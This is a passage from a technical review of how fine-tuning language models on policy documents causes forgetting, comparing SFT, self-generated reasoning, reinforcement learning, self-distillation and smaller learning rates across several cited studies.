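This worked only if the model already tried the hammer often enough. Reinforcement learning compares groups of attempts at the same problem, and the model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch. When the pretraining games showed the switch after two failures in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level succeeded. A model that almost never lets the second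 bag go free may likewise need worked examples before it can learn the rule from rewards.

A first test on a real model, OLMo-3-7B, suggested the opposite. After one failure, the model switched away from a rule 95% of the time when its prior for that rule was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. Part of the gap existed before any failure, and the model did not play whole games well enough for the reinforcement-learning experiment. In a real model, a strong prior may reflect how reliable a rule was in the training text as well as how often it appeared, two factors that the small-model experiments kept separate. The puzzle results therefore show that familiarity need not make a model slower to abandon a rule, but they do not show that Qwen3's prior is harmless.

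### What the overshadowing study measured

Liu and colleagues state that forgetting is "especially pronounced in well-trained language models" and cite *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). That paper examines a different problem, in which common knowledge suppresses less common knowledge, and does not show that well-trained models forget more. For example, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, as if the word "African" were missing.

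Researchers trained models on pairs of statement types, one more common than the other. They measured how often the models gave the common answer when the rare one was correct, divided by how often they gave the common answer correctly. This ratio rose linearly with the logarithm of each of three quantities: how much more common the dominant statements were, how long the shared wording was compared with the distinguishing words, and how large the model was. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models on artificial facts.

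These experiments did not test whether a model lost an old ability after new training. Larger models suppressed rare knowledge more, which comes closest to supporting the claim that stronger reasoning models forget more, but a model can suppress knowledge without having forgotten it.

The result does matter for a rule with one exception. If the training data contains 50 regular members for every silver member, the model may learn to charge everyone $50. The word "silver" is also easier to overlook in a long query. More examples of the exception might help, and the airline can add them without knowing the model's prior.

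### From single facts to branching rules

Most of these experiments changed single facts or used small artificial worlds, whereas an airline agent works through several steps and can go wrong at any of them. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of work. They trained Qwen3-4B on changes to programming functions and asked it to write code that used them. The model solved 17.7% of the tasks at the first attempt with ordinary LoRA and 20.4% with CoRSA. It solved 15.4% when the prompt described the change, so the tasks were hard even when the model didn't have to remember anything.

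Qwen3 may have failed to follow a substitute policy because of overlap, or because it had stopped using documents in its prompt. A test with a real conflict would be more informative. Experimenters could change one of the nine allowances in τ-bench's baggage table, train models with weaker and stronger knowledge of the original on the new version, and then test them on all nine allowances and some unrelated tasks. Errors in the eight unchanged allowances would suggest overlap. If a model gave the original figure for the changed allowance, that would show that the old rule had overridden the new one.

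## Training with and without the model's own reasoning

The experiments on single facts mostly trained models on questions and answers without reasoning. A policy agent usually reasons before it acts, and trainers can include that reasoning in the training data. Chain-of-thought data could help in three ways.

Training on the model's own reasoning could show it how to apply a rule. For the silver member with two bags, the final action contains only a 0 for paid bags. A gold member in business class with three bags would get the same 0, so the number alone gives little clue to the rule. In the reasoning, the model works through the missing steps, noting that a silver member in economy gets two free bags and so has nothing to pay.

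Including reasoning in the training examples could also help a reasoning model keep reasoning, since it may learn to skip that step if it trains on examples without it. If the model wrote the reasoning itself, training should require smaller changes to its output probabilities.

### Why familiar wording costs less

Suppose a model reasons about the baggage request with the policy in its prompt, and trainers then remove the policy and train the model on what it wrote. The table compares that text with gold reasoning in another style. It shows made-up probabilities that the model would assign to each part without the policy in its prompt, counting each part as one token.

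| Part of the reasoning | Gold: probability | Gold: loss | Own: probability | Own: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Membership ("silver") | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Linking word | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Free bags ("two") | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Paid bags ("0") | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Total | | 8.11 | | 2.99 |

The last two tokens carry the new rule and add 2.30 to the loss in both cases. The three wording tokens, which have nothing to do with the rule, account for 72% of the loss with gold reasoning and 23% with the model's own. The model calculates each token's probability, p, from a raw score, which training pushes up in proportion to 1 − p. The pushes on the wording tokens add up to 2.25 with gold reasoning and 0.6 with the model's own, so less of the training goes into changing how the model writes when it trains on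 its own reasoning.

### Gold and self-generated reasoning in Qwen3

In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reasoning on Qwen3-32B. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without the policy in the prompt.

| Trajectories | SFT, gold | SFT, own | CAP-CPT and SFT, gold | CAP-CPT and SFT, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
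| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 19 | 27 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 24 | 39 | 45 |
| 20,000 | 31 | 37 | 41 | 49 |
| 30,000 | 36 | 46 | 47 | 58 |

The paper labels these results task level 3 and workflow level 5. But its other experiments stop at workflow level 3, and the gold results are identical to those for task level 5 and workflow level 3, so the two numbers appear to be swapped.

Qwen3 did better when trained with its own reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons, by 3 to 11 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but ten results in the same direction would rarely occur by chance. The best trained version completed 58% of tasks, compared with 53% for the untrained model with the policy in its prompt.

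This test measures how well Qwen3 learned the new policy, not what it forgot. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the substitution, override or referral tests with self-generated reasoning, so their results don't show whether Qwen3 trained that way could still follow a different policy in its prompt. They also did not test Qwen2.5 with self-generated reasoning. With gold reasoning, Qwen2.5 reached 85%, 38 points above Qwen3 trained the same way and 27 points above Qwen3 trained on its own reasoning. The source of the reasoning therefore explains at most part of the gap between the two models.

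It is also unclear why Qwen3's own reasoning worked better. Its wording may have been more familiar to the model, or the text may have been longer or contained more useful steps. Even with SFT on Qwen3's own reasoning, there was the small drop on τ-bench, though that may have been chance.

### When the reasoning disappears

Many training sets contain no reasoning in the format that reasoning models use. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied how LoRA training on 2,674 chemistry questions affected four reasoning models. The training answers included explanations, but these were outside the marked block where the models normally reason.

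When training examples lack reasoning, trainers can put an empty reasoning block before the answer (empty-think) or leave the block out (no-think). Twist and colleagues counted reasoning as valid if the block was complete, had some content and could be separated from the answer, whether or not the reasoning was correct. The percentages below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over two runs with 256 questions per test.

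| Training format | Chemistry: correct | Chemistry: valid reasoning | School maths: correct | School maths: valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| Empty-think | 54.1 | 0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| No-think | 52.3 | 0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Empty block left out of the loss | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Only the answer in the loss | 45.1 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
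| Reasoning written by GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

In chemistry, Qwen3's accuracy nearly doubled after training, while valid reasoning disappeared. A company that checked only the answers would see the improvement and miss the loss of valid reasoning. Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its responses. Before training, 27% of its chemistry responses broke off mid-reasoning and gave no usable answer. Among complete responses, accuracy rose less, from about 40% to 54%.

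Empty-think training lowered the model's score on school maths by 16 points, although the training data contained no maths. The model was right 98% of the time when it still reasoned properly. The share of responses in which it started reasoning but didn't finish rose from 1.6% to 18.2%, which accounts for almost the entire loss. If all of these interrupted responses were wrong, the responses with an empty reasoning block, 22% of the total, must have been right more than 90% of the time. So skipping the reasoning did little harm on these easy problems, though it may do more on policies with deeply nested conditions.

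The loss formula shows why training on an empty reasoning block is harmful. A reasoning model almost never closes its reasoning block immediately. If it gives the closing marker a probability of 0.001, that one token adds 6.9 to the loss, and every training example pushes the marker's probability up. Leaving the block out of the loss removes this push. In Qwen3-8B, this preserved most of the reasoning, but final chemistry accuracy was 9 to 11 points lower than with empty-think.

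Qwen3 kept the habit even better when trained on reasoning from another model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. But the same data damaged Olmo-3-7B. The share of its school maths answers with valid reasoning fell from 99.6% to 21.9%, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 21.1%, mostly because it stopped before closing its reasoning block. The best format for training examples without reasoning also varied by model. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept valid reasoning in 71% of chemistry answers with empty-think and in none with no-think, whereas Qwen3 kept its maths skills better with no-think, so a company has to test the format on the model it plans to use.

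Twist and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment once with Qwen3-14B. Valid reasoning again disappeared under both formats while accuracy rose, and the three remedies again preserved it. This shows that a larger model can also lose valid reasoning, but it doesn't show that a larger model is more fragile. When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths or code instead, the loss of reasoning was often greatest in the subject it was trained on.

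That pattern shows one way gold reasoning could have displaced Qwen3's own reasoning in the policy experiment. If Liu and colleagues placed the gold reasoning outside the marked block, Qwen3 may have learned to skip the block on tasks that resembled the training data. It would then do badly with a replacement policy but keep its IFEval score, because IFEval prompts look very different from that data. Counting the valid reasoning blocks in Qwen3's failed answers would test this.

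### Severe forgetting in a weaker model

Training a model on supplied reasoning does not guarantee that it keeps its abilities. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on a policy with 13 tools and 24 rules about which version of a tool to use for which customer. The untrained model scored 21.5 out of 100 even with the policy in its prompt, so it was weak at this task. For each of the 451 training examples, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the correct answer and wrote reasoning that led to it.

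| Training | Tool policy | MMMU-Pro (images and text) | MMLU-Pro (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, policy in prompt for the first score | 21.5 | 31.9 | 31.7 |
| SFT on answers only | 40.8 | 27.9 | 28.9 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 54.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 72.2 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| TriMPI | 81.1 | 30.1 | 35.8 |

Adding reasoning to the same 451 examples raised the policy score by 14 points, which is good evidence that a model learns how to apply rules from reasoning. But adding reasoning also cut both general scores to about 10, roughly what a model would get by guessing on questions with ten options. Training on answers alone lowered those scores by only three or four points.

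The model probably still had the underlying knowledge, because reinforcement learning on the same tool policy recovered more than half of the lost points without teaching any general knowledge. SFT may have lowered the scores by teaching the model a way of responding that didn't suit the general tests.

The damage did not appear with two other sets of ten policies each, which took the form of decision trees. Each set came with about 2,500 reasoning examples, and after SFT on these, both general scores stayed at or above their original level. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting on the small tool-policy dataset. The number of updates cannot explain it, since the tool policy took about 140 and the decision trees about 200. But the model went through the tool examples ten times and the decision-tree examples five times.

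The source of the reasoning does not explain the difference either. The model wrote the reasoning for the set of decision-tree policies in plain text, and Claude wrote it for the set that included pictures, but training on either set caused no loss on the general tests. The results did differ on a safety test in which the model judged whether a response was harmful. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 82% after training on its own reasoning and to 53% after training on Claude's. Using the model's own reasoning may have limited the drop, but the pictures in the second set could also explain the gap.

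TriMPI, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the whole training text, including the policy document. Image tokens do not count towards the loss.
2. SFT on reasoning and answers follows, without the policy in the prompt.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model makes half of its attempts with the policy in the prompt and half without. Training treats all of them as if the policy had been absent. Attempts made with the policy are more likely to succeed, so the model has more good examples to learn from.

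The first stage raised the SFT score on the tool policy from 54.5 to 65.5, and the full method reached 81.1 while keeping the general scores close to or above their original level. Wang and colleagues did not run the general tests after the first two stages alone, so it is unclear which part of the method protected the model. Accuracy on the safety test still fell to between 75% and 77%, so the protection was incomplete.

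### Forgetting with self-generated answers

Lin and Han (*Surgical Post-Training*, 2026) tested the effect of the answers' source more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, using correct answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct answers from the model itself, or the model's own wrong answers after Gemini had corrected them with as few changes as possible. All the answers contained worked steps, but Qwen3 ran with its reasoning block left empty.

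| Source of answers | Qwen3: maths | Qwen3: IFEval | Llama: maths | Llama: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 83.0 | 18.6 | 73.6 |
| Gemini | 41.0 | 79.6 | 18.0 | 62.1 |
| The model itself | 47.3 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 71.2 |
| The model, corrected by Gemini | 50.5 | 80.0 | 19.9 | 68.6 |

Training on self-generated answers reduced the drop in general instruction following from 3.4 points to 1.5 in Qwen3 and from 11.5 to 2.4 in Llama. This supports the idea that familiar text requires smaller changes. Self-generated answers did not prevent forgetting, though, and on one test they led to a worse result than Gemini's answers. Qwen3's score on Connect Four positions fell from 10.9 to 3.1 after training on its own answers but was 12.0 after training on Gemini's.

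The models' own correct answers also taught them very little maths, since they could already solve those problems. A company faces the same limit if it collects reasoning only from tasks that a model completes. The corrected answers taught the models more maths but caused more forgetting on IFEval.

Llama was much worse at maths than Qwen3, yet it lost more on IFEval with all three kinds of answers. It was also trained on fewer examples and at a lower learning rate. Like the result from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this counts against the idea that severe forgetting mainly affects strong models.

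A model can forget even when it trains on its own words. Lin and Han attribute this to the SFT loss, which keeps pushing probabilities up after the model has learned an example. The push on a single token shrinks as its probability approaches 1. But a 500-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 has a probability of only 0.7% as a whole, and the pushes of 0.01 on each token add up to 5.

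Their remedy compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original. For a question x and an answer y, they calculate

r = β ln [p_trained(y | x) / p_original(y | x)]

and multiply the push on the whole answer by 1 − σ(r), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)). They set β to 0.1. At the start, r is 0 and the multiplier is 0.5. If training raises each of 500 tokens from a probability of 0.90 to 0.94, r reaches about 2.2 and the multiplier falls to 0.10. Training on that example then slows to a fifth of its initial strength.

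With the corrected answers, this change kept Qwen3's IFEval score at 83.7, compared with 80.0 under ordinary SFT. But the model's maths score ended at 45.3, below where it started, so it may have forgotten less because it learned less. The complete method, which also lowers the probability of the original wrong answers, raised the maths score to 52.1 and IFEval to 84.8. However, Lin and Han used a learning rate five times lower for this method than for SFT, and Joshi and colleagues found that a lower rate alone can greatly reduce forgetting.

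### Damage that appears only later

A model trained on its own reasoning may also seem intact, then lose its maths ability when it is trained further. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems. One adapter saw 579 solutions about eight times each, another saw 4,480 solutions once each, and a third saw the first adapter's 579 problems about eight times each, with a new solution each time. Sheikh then continued training each adapter on everyday instructions, either for a full pass through the data or for 20 updates at three times the learning rate. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

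| Training solutions | After reasoning training | After one pass of instructions | After 20 harsher updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579, repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| New solutions to the same 579 problems | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

All three versions looked equally good at first, but only the one with repeated solutions broke down later. The third version rules out the small number of problems as the cause. The effect went in the same direction in further runs, but its size varied widely. After the harsher updates, the version with repeated solutions lost 13 to 61 points more than the version that saw each solution once.

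Repeating the training text mattered more than where it came from. With solutions from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the version trained on them repeatedly fell to 33.7% after the harsher updates, while the version trained on each solution once stayed at 94.6%. A model can therefore become fragile even when trained on its own reasoning, and training on another model's reasoning can be safe.

Sheikh opened the reasoning block for the model in these tests, so the loss did not come from the model skipping its reasoning. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the ability, so it had not disappeared. The adapter's paired matrices may explain the damage. The size of one matrix affects how strongly an update to the other changes the model. Repetition made the matrices larger, and later updates then moved the weights 1.6 times as far as in the version that saw each solution once. Sheikh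 did not test whether this caused the damage. Merging the old adapter into the model and training a new one did prevent the loss after one pass of instructions, but not after the harsher updates.

An airline could run into this problem if it trains a policy into an adapter and later updates the same adapter for other purposes. More varied solutions may not solve it for new rules, because the maths training drew on an ability the model already had. When the model was trained on an artificial skill it lacked at the start, repetition mainly hindered learning, and the version trained on new solutions lost the most in later training.

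### What each experiment supports

| Experiment | Shows how to apply a rule | Keeps reasoning in use | Own wording demands smaller changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Possible, not tested separately | Possible, not tested separately | Fits the higher scores, but forgetting not measured |
| Twist and colleagues | Not tested | Supported in three of four models | Not needed to preserve reasoning in those three |
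| Wang and colleagues | Supported by a 14-point gain | Not tested | Weak support from the safety test |
| Lin and Han | Not tested | Not tested | Supported on IFEval, not on Connect Four |
| Sheikh | Not tested, since the model already had the skill | Supported: the model began to reason in every answer, up from 39% | Little support, since another model's text was equally safe when seen once |

An experiment on Qwen3 could separate the effects that Liu and colleagues did not. Another model could rephrase Qwen3's reasoning while keeping every step and the marked block. If Qwen3 learned the policy less well from the rephrased version than from the original, familiar wording would be the likely reason. If it learned equally well, the advantage over gold reasoning would have to come from the steps or the format. Running the substitution test on both versions would show whether either preserves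 the ability to follow a policy in the prompt.

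## On-policy training against smaller learning rates

A model already assigns high probability to text it generates, so training on that text changes the model less. Several researchers attribute forgetting mainly to off-policy data, which comes from a source other than the model in its current state. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues replied that much of the forgetting in these studies came from poor training settings. The cause matters to a company that trains a model on a policy document, because lowering the learning rate doesn't require the extra computation that on-policy training does.

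### Forgetting and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model attempts a task and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with SFT by training Qwen2.5-3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for each method and kept the runs with the best combinations of scores on new and old tasks. As the model improved on the new task, reinforcement learning left its average on six general tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered it. The difference was largest in maths.

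They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

average over x of D_KL(p_original(· | x) ‖ p_trained(· | x))

A company can calculate KL divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. Most of the evidence comes from a small image network that learned to classify digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Forgetting was measured as lost accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

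On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small when a task has several right answers. Suppose an agent without the baggage rules in its prompt might give the silver member with a second bag one of three replies, whose probabilities are made up for this example.

| Reply | Before training | After ideal on-policy training | After SFT on the airline's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That bag is free" | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
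| "No baggage charge applies" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "That will be $50" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence from the original | | 0.92 | 2.30 |

On-policy training removes the wrong reply and scales up the other two in proportion. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other set of always-correct probabilities diverges less from the original. They also prove that a simple form of reinforcement learning ends at this solution, but only for families of models with a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above. In the image task, that direction predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.

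In this direction, the smallest possible divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of a correct reply. It is 0.92 when p is 0.4 and 6.9 when p is 0.001. A rule the model almost never follows before training therefore requires a large shift under any method. The artificial policies of Liu and colleagues are an extreme case, because the model cannot guess numbers such as 26 and 96.

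In the image task, off-policy SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions, which the researchers could calculate. Forgetting in this task depended on how far the training answers lay from the model's own. The paper does not explain why a shift on the new task should damage unrelated abilities.

### Which part of reinforcement learning protects the model?

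Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026; first released in October 2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion weights. The answers used for SFT came from a much larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. The table shows the points gained on the new task and lost on the other tasks, with a minus sign where the other tasks improved.

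| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

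GRPO differs from SFT in that it uses on-policy data, usually includes a KL penalty for departing from the original model, and weights each attempt by how well it did compared with the group. Chen and colleagues removed the last two in turn. Without the KL penalty, the balance of gains and losses stayed about the same, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older method without the group comparison, usually taught the models less but caused little forgetting in four of the six cases above. The two exceptions were both in instruction following, where Llama lost 7.7 points and Qwen 2.9. That leaves on-policy data as the main explanation, though perhaps not the only one.

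When the researchers collected new answers from Qwen models at the start of each pass through the questions, the models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than sampling at every update. SFT on correct answers collected from the original model only once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. Liu and colleagues also collected Qwen3's own reasoning only once, so their self-generated data may not have protected its older abilities.

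Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. In general-knowledge training, for example, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights had a divergence of 3.0 when trained on its own answers and 9.2 when trained on the larger model's. Yet it lost more points when trained on its own answers, 14.0 against 11.9. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, but a company still should not rely on KL divergence alone to detect forgetting.

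Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting from SFT on self-generated answers, but the model learned less of the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

### How a model can teach itself from a demonstration

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, and many companies have only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use such examples to create on-policy training. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), two copies of the same model act as student and teacher. For the baggage request, it would work like this:

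1. The student receives only the customer's request and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same request, a worked example of a good answer, and an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. The teacher goes through the student's answer and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's, and the process repeats with the next batch of requests.

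If the student starts to write that the second bag costs $50, the teacher, which has seen the example, gives "free" a higher probability at that point, so the student gets a correction to its own mistake in wording close to its own. The student learned less when the teacher never changed, and training became unstable when the teacher always matched the student. Ye and colleagues' on-policy context distillation works in much the same way, with a shared document in the teacher's prompt.

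SDFT relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. In tool use, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right call in 42% of cases without an example and in 100% with one. With the example, its divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. Training with SDFT raised the tool-use score from 42.9 to 70.6, while the general average barely changed, from 65.5 to 65.4. SFT raised the tool-use score only to 63.2 and lowered the general average to 56.0.

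SDFT also helped when Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions with answers but no chains of thought.

| Version | Accuracy on medical questions | Average response in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| After SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| After SDFT | 43.7% | 4,180 |

SFT made the model worse at the task it was training on. Its shorter responses suggest that it learned to reason less, as in the chemistry experiments by Twist and colleagues, although length is only a rough sign of reasoning. In SDFT, the teacher still reasons in its usual way when shown only the final answer, so training doesn't push the student to stop reasoning.

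On-policy sampling accounted for part of the benefit. Training the student on a fixed set of answers written by the teacher worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than the full method. The full method required about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make no sense when there is no text. The method also had trouble teaching a model to write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so.

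For each method, the researchers reported the settings that scored best on the new task. This choice ignores forgetting and is the main target of the reply's criticism.

### The case for smaller learning rates

Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples per weight update.

| Version | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Instruction following | Programming | Average of six general tests |
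|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 41.2 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.4 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 54.3 |
| SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 64.4 |

Before rounding, the smaller settings lowered SFT's tool-use score by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points more of the general average. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A developer who chose settings by the tool-use score alone would have accepted an instruction-following score of 40.1 instead of 69.9 for one more correct answer.

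The same change removed most of the forgetting in Chen and colleagues' Llama experiments. Each cell shows the gain on the new task, followed by the loss on the other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, smaller settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| 8B, instruction following | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
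| 1B, general knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| 1B, instruction following | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

These results show that off-policy training does not have to cause severe forgetting. Compared with low-rate SFT, GRPO still did better on general knowledge with the smaller model and gained more on instruction following with the larger one.

Batch size may partly explain why Chen and colleagues concluded that a lower learning rate teaches too little. In their smaller settings, Joshi and colleagues used 16 or 32 examples per update instead of 128, which gave the model four to eight times as many updates in the same two passes. It is also unclear which learning rate Chen and colleagues used for their larger models. They list 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Joshi and colleagues took a rate ten times higher from the released training script. They reproduced the severe forgetting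 with the higher rate, so Chen and colleagues probably used it too.

The reply does not refute *RL's Razor*, which already compared the best trade-offs over a range of learning rates and whose experiments Joshi and colleagues did not repeat. The two explanations may also overlap, since a lower learning rate could reduce forgetting by keeping the KL divergence small. Joshi and colleagues did not report the divergence. They tracked how far the weights moved, but this did not distinguish the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others.

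### Choosing settings under a forgetting budget

Joshi and colleagues propose deciding in advance how much old performance the model may lose. If ε is that budget in points, the rule is:

choose the settings with the largest gain on the new task, among those whose loss on old abilities is at most ε

Developers should measure both quantities on validation questions and keep separate test questions for the final report. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's gains, in points, under two budgets.

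| New task | SFT, ε = 2 | SDFT, ε = 2 | SFT, ε = 3 | SDFT, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| US bar exam questions | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

With suitable settings, SFT did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, self-distillation had a large advantage once the budget rose to three points. When the researchers weighted new and old scores equally, with no fixed budget, bar exam training lowered the model's maths score by about 19 points with SFT and only 2 with self-distillation. Both methods lowered its instruction-following score by about 23 points.

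Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before mild forgetting became catastrophic. That helps a company that cannot test many settings, but it still needs to test some. On the bar exam, choosing the SDFT settings by the new score alone raised that score by 0.1 points and lowered old performance by 3.1 points.

A full search tested 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size per task. Joshi and colleagues describe a shorter search that starts with the smallest batch and a middle learning rate. If performance on old tasks drops by more than two points, the next run uses a lower rate. Otherwise, it uses a higher one. With four runs per task, this search found the best SFT settings for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the settings it found had a combined score 2.7 points below the best.

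The budget protects only the abilities that the developers measure. An airline that tested only general knowledge and maths could stay within the budget and still end up with an agent that ignores a policy in its prompt, as Qwen3 did in the substitution test.

### A proof that depends on targeted updates

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) compares the two methods mathematically. It treats reasoning as a path through a network of states. Most steps are routine rewording, but a few essential ones lead to a new kind of state. For the silver member, the step from "silver, economy" to "two free bags" would be essential. In self-distillation, the teacher receives a hint that lists only the essential steps of a correct path, while SFT trains on the whole path.

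Uemura and Suzuki prove that self-distillation then changes the model only at the states named in the hints. Training on later tasks with self-distillation never makes an essential step of an earlier task less likely. By contrast, SFT changes the model at every state on the path. If the new paths conflict with some old ones, the probability of those old paths falls towards zero as training continues.

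The proof assumes that related tasks never conflict on an essential step, so it doesn't cover cases where a new rule must replace an old one, such as an airline changing its baggage allowance. It also assumes that the model already handles the routine steps well. Self-distillation leaves any errors in those steps uncorrected, whereas SFT can fix them.

The protection comes more from the short hints than from on-policy sampling. In this simplified model, SFT with a loss computed only on the essential steps would also leave the routine steps unchanged. The theorems support small, targeted updates but don't show whether a lower learning rate would work as well.

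Uemura and Suzuki also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability problems. SFT reduced its algebra performance, and self-distillation preserved it. But they limited how far a hint could shift the teacher's probabilities to a KL divergence of 0.1, which also limited how much self-distillation could change the model.

### Forgetting within reinforcement learning

On-policy training can also undo its own progress. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on a fixed set of questions. A question gives no training signal when all attempts at it succeed or all fail, so the model learns from different questions as it changes. Training may stop reinforcing an ability the model had, and the model may then lose it.

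Average accuracy can hide this, so the researchers recorded the model's best success rate so far on each test question. The rise from the starting rate to the best rate is the attained gain, and the fall from the best rate to the current one is the unrecovered loss. For Qwen3-8B-Base on competition maths, the averages were

28.2 (attained gain) − 17.5 (unrecovered loss) = 10.7 points of net improvement

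A company that looked only at the net figure would see steady progress and miss the 17.5 points.

To test whether the changing data was responsible, the researchers saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT. They trained one copy of each model on the answers in their original order and another in random order. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject. The difference was largest for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, which lost 12.4 points on programming with the original order and 4.3 with the random one. Both copies saw the same text, so the order must have caused the difference.

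The learning rate also mattered for reinforcement learning. In one test on maths, training collapsed at the two highest rates, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, and a KL penalty did not reliably prevent it. These rates are lower than the ones that worked well for SFT, so a company cannot assume that a safe rate for one method is safe for the other.

Shen and colleagues measured forgetting on the same kind of task the model was practising, while the earlier comparisons measured it on unrelated abilities. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore keep more of its general knowledge than one trained with SFT and still lose some of the new skill during training.

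### Could the learning rate explain Qwen3's results?

Liu and colleagues report no comparison of learning rates, so their results give no evidence that the settings suited Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 equally well.

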